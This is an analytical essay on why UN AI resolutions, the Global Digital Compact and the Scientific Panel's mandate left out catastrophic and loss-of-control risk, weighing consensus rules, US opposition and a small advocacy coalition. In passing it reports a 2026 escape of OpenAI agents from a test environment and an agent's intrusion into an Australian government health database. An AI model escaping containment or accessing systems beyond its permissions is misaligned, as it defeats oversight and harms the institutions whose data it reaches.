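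Governments had other places to discuss military AI. The Pact for the Future refers autonomous weapons to a group of government experts and asks for continued study of military AI, as Just Security notes. Russia told the Security Council in 2025 that the Council's work on AI would duplicate such efforts, according to the Stimson Center. The United States wrote in its *Submission by the United States of America* that talks on military AI should not be "driven by fear and speculation over hypothetical capabilities". Governments with these views would probably have fought any Assembly text that covered both weapons and chatbots, so leaving weapons out made agreement on the rest much easier.

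The advocates' loss is harder to measure. The Panel's mandate plainly covers a company losing control of a civilian model, and plainly excludes a government using the same model to design a pathogen for its weapons programme. Many cases are less clear, because a hospital and a defence ministry can use the same frontier model and the Compact does not define where the military domain begins. Global Partners Digital warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems.

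The exclusion also separated frontier AI from the part of the UN with the most experience discussing mass death. Arms control diplomats are used to treaties, inspections and prohibitions. The diplomats who negotiated the Compact dealt mostly with internet access, data and development, so a proposal for inspectors would have seemed out of place.

### Texts that states did not negotiate line by line

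If consensus drafting explains the missing language, texts that did not need consensus should be stronger, and some are. The Compact, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, does not mention existential risk from AI. Two days later, in a speech quoted by Just Security, Guterres told the Assembly that the world faced "two existential threats", the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, in particular AI. The Advisory Body's final report, which no government had to approve, also discusses uncontrollable AI.

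The elements paper is better evidence because it concerns the same process and nearly the same people as resolution 79/325. It summarises what emerged from consultations with member states, so early warnings presumably had some support among them in February 2025. The Panel's mandate in August did not include early warnings. The UN General Assembly adopted the United Nations (2025) draft of 24 June almost unchanged, and the adopted wording is more cautious than the paper on every point that matters to the advocates.

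Other texts do not fit the pattern. The Advisory Body was equally free to endorse the fear of extinction and did not. States did not negotiate the co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue line by line either, yet its areas of agreement leave out frontier systems. However, any list of points on which governments agree will leave out the disputed ones, whoever writes it. States did negotiate the Pact for the Future for months, and they kept its reference to existential risks, though without tying it to AI.

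Guterres may also have used stronger language than the Assembly because he was more worried than most governments, not because he had no co-authors. It is fairer to compare what governments said on their own with what they signed together. At the same General Assembly session, President Biden spoke of AI's "profound risks" and President Boric of Chile recalled Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm humanity. According to Just Security's account, the threats that leaders described in detail were mostly disinformation and election interference. So in 2024 there were not many governments with firm positions on loss of control for the Compact to leave out. Pakistan, Liberia and others were speaking much more directly by September 2026, but the Assembly had already finished its main texts on civilian AI.

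### Does consensus create disagreement or only transmit it?

The main argument against this view is that a consensus rule only gives effect to governments' objections. If no government had objected to a sentence on catastrophic risk, it would have passed, as "new risks for humanity" did. Attributing the removal to the rule therefore somewhat misplaces the cause and leaves unexplained why some governments objected.

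Majority rule would help the advocates a great deal only if most states wanted a strong text. Suppose that the five blocs in the model had ideals of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8, which are also invented numbers. Consensus would still allow a text of at most 2, and majority rule would allow at most 4, because only one bloc would accept 8. Nothing in the drafting records shows that most states wanted a strong text in 2024 or 2025.

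The Assembly can also vote when enough states want something that others oppose. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia among those against. Any member state could have tabled a resolution on frontier AI and sought a vote. Supporters of the Compact and the Panel sensibly preferred consensus because the most advanced laboratories are in the United States and China. A majority can pass a recommendation over both countries' objections, but it would be unlikely to change what happens there.

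Still, consensus can give a mild objection more weight than a vote would. In a vote, a government that mildly dislikes a sentence may abstain or go along with its allies. Under consensus, its objection can count for as much as another government's vital interest, particularly late at night on the last day of talks. Consensus also protects objectors from public scrutiny. A recorded vote on early warnings would have identified the governments opposed, as the 2026 vote on the Panel's members did. The drafts of the Compact and of resolution 79/325 do not identify the governments that wanted early warnings removed, so those governments never had to defend the decision in public.

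## The view that United States opposition was decisive

In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Scientific Panel's members. That vote was public, but the drafts of the UN's AI texts do not name the governments that objected to particular wording. Seven months after the vote, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". These events suggest that the advocates won little because the United States, which has most of the leading laboratories and a veto in the Security Council, did not want what they were asking for.

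### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024 the United States was leading the UN's work on AI. Its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that resolution 78/265 aimed to build "international consensus on a shared approach" to AI, according to an Associated Press story in the Dumas Clarion (2024). That December, the Biden administration made a briefing on AI a signature event of its month as Security Council president, according to the United Nations. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance in his speech *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Council about more destructive cyberattacks and the surveillance of journalists, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*.

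Trump returned to office in January 2025, but at first little changed at the UN. In August his delegation let the AI resolution, 79/325, pass by consensus. At the same meeting it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The delegation was therefore willing to stand alone, but chose not to over AI. Perhaps it considered the resolution harmless. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote that the new bodies looked as if they would be "mostly powerless", Newsday reported.

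The tone changed in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, addressed the Security Council. He said the United States "totally" rejected all efforts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, notes that his remarks took less than five minutes.

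A day earlier, however, Trump had proposed to the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and he said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The proposal did not include any checks on AI itself.

In February 2026 the American representative registered a "strong objection" to the Scientific Panel "as currently constituted" and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with Ukraine and Tunisia abstaining and 72 member states not voting. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but suspected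 that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest.

The United States still took part in the first Global Dialogue that July, but only at working level. In September Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. His wording left room for talks that led to no rules or institutions.

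### The administration's case

The American statement of February 2026 began with sovereignty. The representative said that AI would "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century" and that the UN should not try to regulate or stifle it. She wanted the UN to concentrate on its "core missions", which she listed as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. A government that sees AI this way has an obvious reason to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where it has one vote out of 193.

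Trump put more weight on growth. In *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Trump told the Assembly he would not hold back a technology he expected to have greater effects than the industrial revolution. Trump added that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all".

His domestic policy followed the same line. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its release. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the order and the American role in Geneva.

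The administration made two further arguments outside the UN, one about censorship and the other about China. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised that American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship, and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who spoke for the United States in Geneva, likewise stressed "liberty-preserving" uses of AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that many international bodies, including the UN, had proposed burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

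The Panel is not allowed to prescribe anything, so the charge that the UN wanted to regulate AI does not fit it. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in their first report because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. But a defender of the American vote could reply that weak bodies tend to grow stronger. Advocates cite the climate panel, which was created nine years before binding targets for cutting emissions, as a reason for patience. In his comparison with global warming, Trump draws on the same history but sees it as a warning.

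The concern about censorship has some basis too. Resolution 78/265 and other UN texts on AI deal with the integrity of information, and rules against disinformation can end up restricting speech, especially when governments that jail journalists help to write them. This is a reason to oppose particular clauses, but not to oppose a ban on designing pathogens with AI or a requirement to report when a model escapes from a test environment.

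Concern about Chinese influence may even be a reason for the United States to take part. After the February vote, China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while Britain and the European Union pressed it to protect its independence and scientific rigour. The United States would have been their natural ally, but it had just voted against the Panel.

The administration was also less hostile to controlling AI companies than its speeches suggest. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model, according to Roytburg. In a post that called the existential threat a "hoax", Trump boasted of his government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI firms. He objected to anyone outside Washington holding such power. Ishaq Dar of Pakistan complained to the Council that a handful of capitals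 would decide for everyone, and the White House apparently intended Washington to be one of them.

### Why one state weighs so much

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent, according to Scientific Panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies. If every government except the United States signed a treaty limiting frontier AI, the treaty would cover only about a quarter of that computing power.

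The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows how such a treaty can turn out. It took effect in 2005 with binding emissions targets, but they did not apply to the two largest emitters. The United States had refused to ratify the protocol, and China, as a developing country, had no target under it.

The American veto rules out the other route to binding rules, a Security Council decision. Accounts of the Council's AI meetings mention no draft resolution on frontier AI, so the United States apparently never had to use its veto. Governments seldom spend months on a text they expect one member to veto. Even a mild joint position was hard to reach. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security with the support of only France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Britain and South Korea, which had both organised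 Council meetings on AI, were members at the time but did not join. The American veto can hardly explain the lack of support, because joint statements cannot be vetoed.

The United States also has influence through its funding. It owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, the largest share of any member, and the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources. When the United States pays late, every new UN body has less money.

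Other countries have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips, and the European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. But these governments have strong reasons to stay close to the United States. Tanner and colleagues report that at a summit in June 2026, the Netherlands and the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and Taiwan endorsed its principles. At the same summit, 34 countries signed a statement with the United States in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

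Costa Rica and El Salvador also joined Pax Silica that month. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiation of resolution 79/325, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the Global Dialogue. Neither government seems to have thought it had to choose between the UN's work and Washington's. A state can support a UN expert panel and cooperate with the United States on chips with almost no difficulty, but doing both would be much harder if the UN proposed inspecting American laboratories.

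*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration and its allies as lonely in insisting that American AI must accelerate without ground rules from governments. The February vote supports this description, since almost no other country sided with the United States. The Panel went ahead because the majority outvoted Washington. A majority would not have been enough for prohibitions and inspections, because 117 votes cannot compel a laboratory in San Francisco to comply.

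### How far China's support extends

In public, China took nearly the opposite position. It voted for the Panel, and it does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). On a visit to Washington in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, had already told the Security Council in July 2023 that people needed to be able to press a pause button at critical moments.

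China was building its own organisation at the same time. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. That figure presumably includes China, since Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner nations, mainly from the Global South. Chinese officials present the organisation, provisionally based in Shanghai, as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues believe China aims to build an alternative structure for AI governance, which would fit poorly with a central role for the UN. The organisation can coexist with the UN as long as it mainly offers training and technology. If it began to set safety standards, its members would have to decide which forum took precedence.

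None of this shows that China would accept limits on its own laboratories. Before the 2026 Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China supported the call, according to Roytburg. China may have withheld support because it disliked a European initiative, so its absence is only weak evidence that it opposes binding rules. But the call was Beijing's clearest opportunity that September to endorse such rules for frontier AI.

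The Chinese government has the legal means to restrain companies. Since August 2023, firms that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and undergo security assessments if their services can influence public opinion. But these rules deal largely with content and exempt models that a developer does not offer to the public. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents began in a test environment, so a loss of control can start at a stage the Chinese rules do not cover.

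American opposition also makes China's intentions harder to judge. As long as the United States refuses any global inspectorate, China can safely praise strict rules without having to say whether it would admit inspectors to the laboratories of DeepSeek or Moonshot, two of its leading AI developers. Its record on nuclear inspections gives some reason to doubt that it would, since China chooses which of its sites international inspectors may visit.

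China has reasons both to support and to oppose a cap on the most capable models. A cap might appeal to Beijing because it would stop the American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. But verification would expose how advanced, or how far behind, the Chinese laboratories are. A cap combined with continued American controls on chip exports would suit Beijing least, since China would lose its chance to overtake and gain nothing in return.

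Chinese specialists have been cautious about what China and the United States could agree on. *China US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, quotes one who called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow work on clearly shared risks, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She also warned that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

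### The September 2026 understanding on AI incidents

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two governments held no official AI talks for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume talks.

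On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI" because Trump dislikes the term AI, so the channel is meant for incidents with AI in general, not only with machines that surpass people.

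Such a channel could help in a case like the one the Chinese specialist described. Suppose an American company's agents escaped and broke into hospital computers in Chengdu. A quick message could persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident before anyone planned a response, though it would not stop the agents.

The understanding contains little even for that purpose. Seven weeks later, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The announced terms do not limit what a laboratory may build or release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. By contrast, the two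 sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which found no major breakthrough in the summit.

The talks continued in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" operations, a large difference for an air force that uses AI to pick targets every day. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous"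 Chinese models.

Two days before the September announcement, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman had asked the Security Council for better reporting of AI incidents. They can't be credited with the channel between Washington and Beijing, because American officials had announced plans for it before the two presidents met, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The understanding also leaves out the other 191 members of the UN. For example, the channel would not have warned Australia that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, an intrusion that the Australian prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

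The Trump administration was thus prepared to discuss AI risks with its main rival while rejecting global governance at the UN. It opposed the forum and binding limits, but could accept narrow arrangements that did not restrict its own companies. This gave advocates an opening to seek incident reporting, but not licences or a cap on capabilities.

### Whether the dates fit

If American opposition decided the outcome, the advocates should have done much better while the United States was cooperating. They did not.

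| Period | American position | Result for the advocates | Could American opposition explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Leads the drafting of resolution 78/265 | No mention of catastrophic risk | No |
| April–September 2024 | Calls new panels premature, accepts the Compact | Negotiators remove early warning and safety standards | In part |
| February–August 2025 | Trump in office; accepts resolution 79/325 | Negotiators remove early warnings and capabilities | Possibly, but no record shows it |
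| February 2026 | Votes against the Panel's members | The Assembly appoints them anyway | No |
| September 2026 | Rejects global governance | The Council discusses frontier AI and decides nothing | Probably |

Resolution 78/265 is the hardest case for this view, because the United States wrote the first draft. The Biden administration did not object to the word "catastrophic". In November 2023, at Britain's AI safety summit, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which uses the word to describe harm from frontier models. The UN resolution that the administration sponsored four months later does not contain it. The administration wanted the whole Assembly to support a text about development, and presumably saw no advantage in a dispute over extinction.

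A broader version of the view, which counts reluctance under Biden as well as Trump, fits the dates better. In April 2024 the Biden administration privately called proposals for new UN panels and funds premature while publicly praising international cooperation on AI. Both administrations preferred to deal with the dangers of frontier AI outside the UN, among allies or directly with Beijing, and neither wanted a UN agency with authority over American companies. Biden's officials tried to limit what the UN would create, and Trump's attacked the results. This reluctance may help explain why the advocates got no inspectorate, but it explains the missing wording less well, since Washington had accepted stronger language elsewhere.

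The evidence for 2025 is ambiguous. American diplomats may have asked for early warnings to be removed from the Panel's mandate, which would also explain why they let the resolution pass in August. But negotiators had cut similar language from the Compact a year earlier, when the US administration was friendlier, so the 2025 removal could have happened without a change of president.

American opposition mattered most in 2026. By then the Council had heard a direct request for prohibitions and verification, several governments wanted binding rules, and the United States, a permanent member, had ruled them out. If Washington had supported the advocates that September, a Council resolution would at least have been worth drafting. It might still have failed, because Russia and China also have vetoes. Russia had argued a year earlier that the Council's work on AI duplicated efforts elsewhere,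 and China had not said what it would accept for its own companies.

A willing United States government could have required American AI laboratories by law to obtain licences, run tests and report incidents. These rules would have covered most of the world's frontier AI development without a UN vote.

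## The view that the coalition was too small and worked elsewhere

This view explains the advocates' poor results without assuming a powerful opponent. Few states and organisations pressed the UN on catastrophic risk between 2023 and 2025, and they started late. Most of the wider movement's effort went into summits, testing institutes and legislation. Advocates who believed that national law could cover most frontier AI development had little reason to spend years in UN committees, and many did not do so.

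### Who made the case at the UN

Britain came closest of any government to sponsoring the cause. It convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, but it had announced its own AI safety summit a month earlier, and its foreign secretary used the meeting to promote that summit. Over the next two years, no government appears to have proposed a General Assembly resolution on frontier AI. The most forceful speakers, such as Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, came to the Council as invited experts, who talk for a few minutes and have no part in drafting or voting.

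The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva, was one of the few organisations that stayed. It was founded in 2021 to help the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks and narrowed its work to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It supported people working on the Global Digital Compact, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and ran workshops in New York and Geneva. The first full draft of the Compact appeared in April 2024, so the institute had specialised in AI for little more than a year when the bargaining started.

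The institute's money came from a small circle of donors who worried about the same risks. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund was the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it that November. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended a further $1,461,194 over two years, according to Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. That is about $730,000 a year, probably enough to pay for a small office in Geneva but little in New York.

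Other advocates visited New York in September 2025, when AI Safety Connect, a series of events for governments, companies and researchers, held its second meeting during the General Assembly's opening weeks. Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* describes talks by Bengio and by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Aguirre said that "certain systems should not be built or deployed". The organisers had held their first meeting at a summit in Paris and planned the third for one in India, so they were following the summit calendar. The New York meeting also came a month after the Assembly had fixed the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

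Ministers and officials from Finland, South Korea, Singapore and India spoke at the event. According to the published account, they talked about human rights law, public trust and access to the technology. The account quotes nobody from a government on loss of control, even though Bengio and Aguirre were there to talk about it.

### How campaigners build influence at the UN

Only member states can propose resolutions, so an outside group first needs a government. It usually starts with the diplomat who covers the subject at a state's mission, or embassy, to the UN. That diplomat has to persuade the ambassador and the government at home, and then a few missions from other regions. Together, these missions form a core group and draft a text. Core-group members that belong to the G77 or the African Group can argue for the text in those blocs' meetings, which outsiders cannot attend. Other states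 then add their names as sponsors. Diplomats tend to change posts every three or four years, so campaigners must keep winning over new people.

A small state can succeed this way. In 2019 Pacific law students began asking for an opinion from the International Court of Justice on what states owe one another over climate change. Vanuatu, with about 300,000 people, took up the idea in 2021 and assembled a core group of 18 states. The General Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, with 132 states as sponsors. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took longer. They launched their coalition in 2013, and Austria led the Assembly's first resolution on the subject ten years later.

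The frontier risk advocates had famous scientists and access to heads of government, but no country championed their cause as Vanuatu and Austria had championed others. They also had no core group with members in the G77, the largest bloc, so nobody inside it was responsible for requesting a sentence on loss of control. China, by comparison, gathered more than 140 sponsors for its resolution on capacity-building.

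### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited 27 other countries, the European Union, the main AI companies and some researchers and nonprofit organisations, roughly 150 people in total. China and António Guterres attended, as did three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile). The other 165 members of the UN, among them Pakistan, Barbados and the Democratic Republic of Congo, were not invited. On the second day a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before release.

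The Bletchley summit was a success for the advocates. Its declaration referred to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, and no Assembly text on AI has included such a reference. The 28 governments could then have formed a core group at the UN, because they came from several regions and had already accepted the sentence that the advocates needed. Spain, one of the 28, helped to lead the talks on resolution 79/325, although a co-facilitator is supposed to broker agreement, not promote its own wording. The drafts of that resolution and of the Compact contain nothing resembling the Bletchley sentence.

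The summits soon moved away from safety. In Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and to stop developing any model they could not keep within them, but the hosts added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on investment, jobs and public-interest uses. Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, and Britain complained that it included too little about global governance and national security. India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where Guterres asked for his $3 billion fund. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

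This drift weakens the claim that the advocates lost at the UN because they were absent. They were active at the summits, which did not require consensus among 193 states, yet the agenda still moved towards development and growth as more countries joined and hosts with other priorities took over. If the advocates had put the same effort into the Compact, they might have met the same resistance earlier.

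### Testing institutes and domestic law

Much of the movement's practical work went into national bodies. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. The British institute could examine some models before release because companies agreed to give it access. No UN body had comparable staff, computers or agreements. The emphasis of these institutes also shifted. Britain renamed its own the AI Security Institute in 2025, the American one dropped "safety" from its title a few months later, and their international network now has "measurement, evaluation and science" in its name.

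Legislation went further than anything at the UN. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. The code of practice that explains those duties lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess. In September 2025 California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The code and the California law date from the same summer in which diplomats in New York left early warnings out of the Scientific Panel's mandate.

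The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, is an example of where the specialists went. Its annual report for 2024 lists the European code and the first international report on AI risks among the projects that drew on its research. A year later, GovAI reported that former fellows had gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it planned a larger presence in Washington. GovAI also had some involvement with the UN. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, thanks Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's international work, for "invaluable" help with a governance conference the agency held in Geneva, though this was a much smaller role than drafting a resolution.

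These choices were sensible if the aim was to constrain laboratories, because a clause in California law binds OpenAI and Anthropic directly and a UN General Assembly resolution would not have.

### Whether a small forum could act faster

Speed was the advocates' best reason for preferring small forums. Governments at Bletchley asked for a report on the risks of advanced AI, which Bengio chaired, and an interim version appeared six months later, in May 2024. UN members promised a scientific panel on AI in September 2024 but did not receive its preliminary report until 22 months later.

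The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, argued for coordinating the British-led report and the UN's process without merging them. It argued that some contact would give the UN the report's technical depth and give the report more political legitimacy, but that too much could slow or compromise the report and make the UN's process less inclusive. It also expected that the British-led work might have to continue until other processes were established. Almost two more years passed before the UN's Panel published anything.

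Small groups can also agree on plainer language. On 9 November 2026 six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. The text, reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. After three years of UN negotiations, none of the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI contains anything so specific.

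But the Paris signatories bound themselves to very little. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral promised shutdown mechanisms, among other things, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks teeth. The first signatories did not include Google, any Chinese company or the American government. The defence of small forums assumes that the main developers and their governments take part, which was true at Bletchley in 2023 but only partly true in Paris three years later.

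The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent. Only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it at first, in 1987, and every UN member now belongs. But the United States, then the largest producer of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, was among the first to sign, and the negotiations took place under a UN programme. A small start can work if it includes the main producers and gives everyone else a way to join.

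### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland and Norway tried to bring the cause back to the UN in September 2026. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had been phoning other leaders after warnings from inside the industry, including one by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger. Støre said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal's *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that he texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

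Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the appeal at UN headquarters on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met on frontier AI. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
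2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed thresholds of capability.

AFP described these as binding safety measures in The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), which overstates them. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing but did not specify who would make it mandatory. Their institution could call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the text gives it no power to halt the model's development. The wording on danger is also milder than at Bletchley. They wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and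 insisted on human control, but did not use the word "catastrophic".

Even so, the third request revived an idea that the UN's Advisory Body had declined to recommend two years earlier, and this time national leaders endorsed it. The second request offered something to governments that feared a few countries would control AI.

At launch the appeal had 22 supporters from 20 countries and the European Commission. They came from these regions:

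| Region | Countries or institutions | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (2), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission | 13 |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
| Central and South-East Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
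| Oceania | Australia | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | 0 |

Zeff and colleagues call the group behind the new push a club of Western presidents and prime ministers. This description fits the group's origins better than its membership, since five of the 20 countries belong to the G77. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed three days before his foreign minister told the Assembly that Africa must have a stake in the rules. His government evidently saw no conflict between the two positions.

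The missing signatures are more damaging. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Russia is not on the list either, so the appeal had no support from any permanent member of the Security Council. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which leaves the signatories with a tenth at most. Twenty countries are also about a tenth of the General Assembly, where a majority of all members is 97.

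Britain and France stayed out and pursued their own projects. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, and President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris declaration. Five of the six governments that signed in Paris had also signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Carney proposed a "technology stability" body. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which coordinates banking rules among large economies without a treaty. The governments most worried about frontier AI were therefore still dividing their effort among several forums in late 2026.

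Guterres welcomed the appeal, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published that week, Aguirre welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

On 23 November, Guterres and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where he urged member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Prime Minister Mia Mottley reported that participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also asked for regional pools of computer chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's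 minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded her president's appeal. Vanuatu built its majority in much the same way, by attaching its request to the concerns of other states.

### Whether the small coalition was a cause or a symptom

A larger coalition could most plausibly have changed the wording of UN texts. The drafts contained no sentence on loss of control for governments to accept or reject. The G77 got open-source software and open models added to the Dialogue's topics by pressing for changes late in the talks. A core group that included countries such as Kenya and Singapore might have added loss of control to the same list without requiring any government to spend money. Nobody knows whether the topic would have stayed on the list, but a failed attempt would at least have shown which governments objected.

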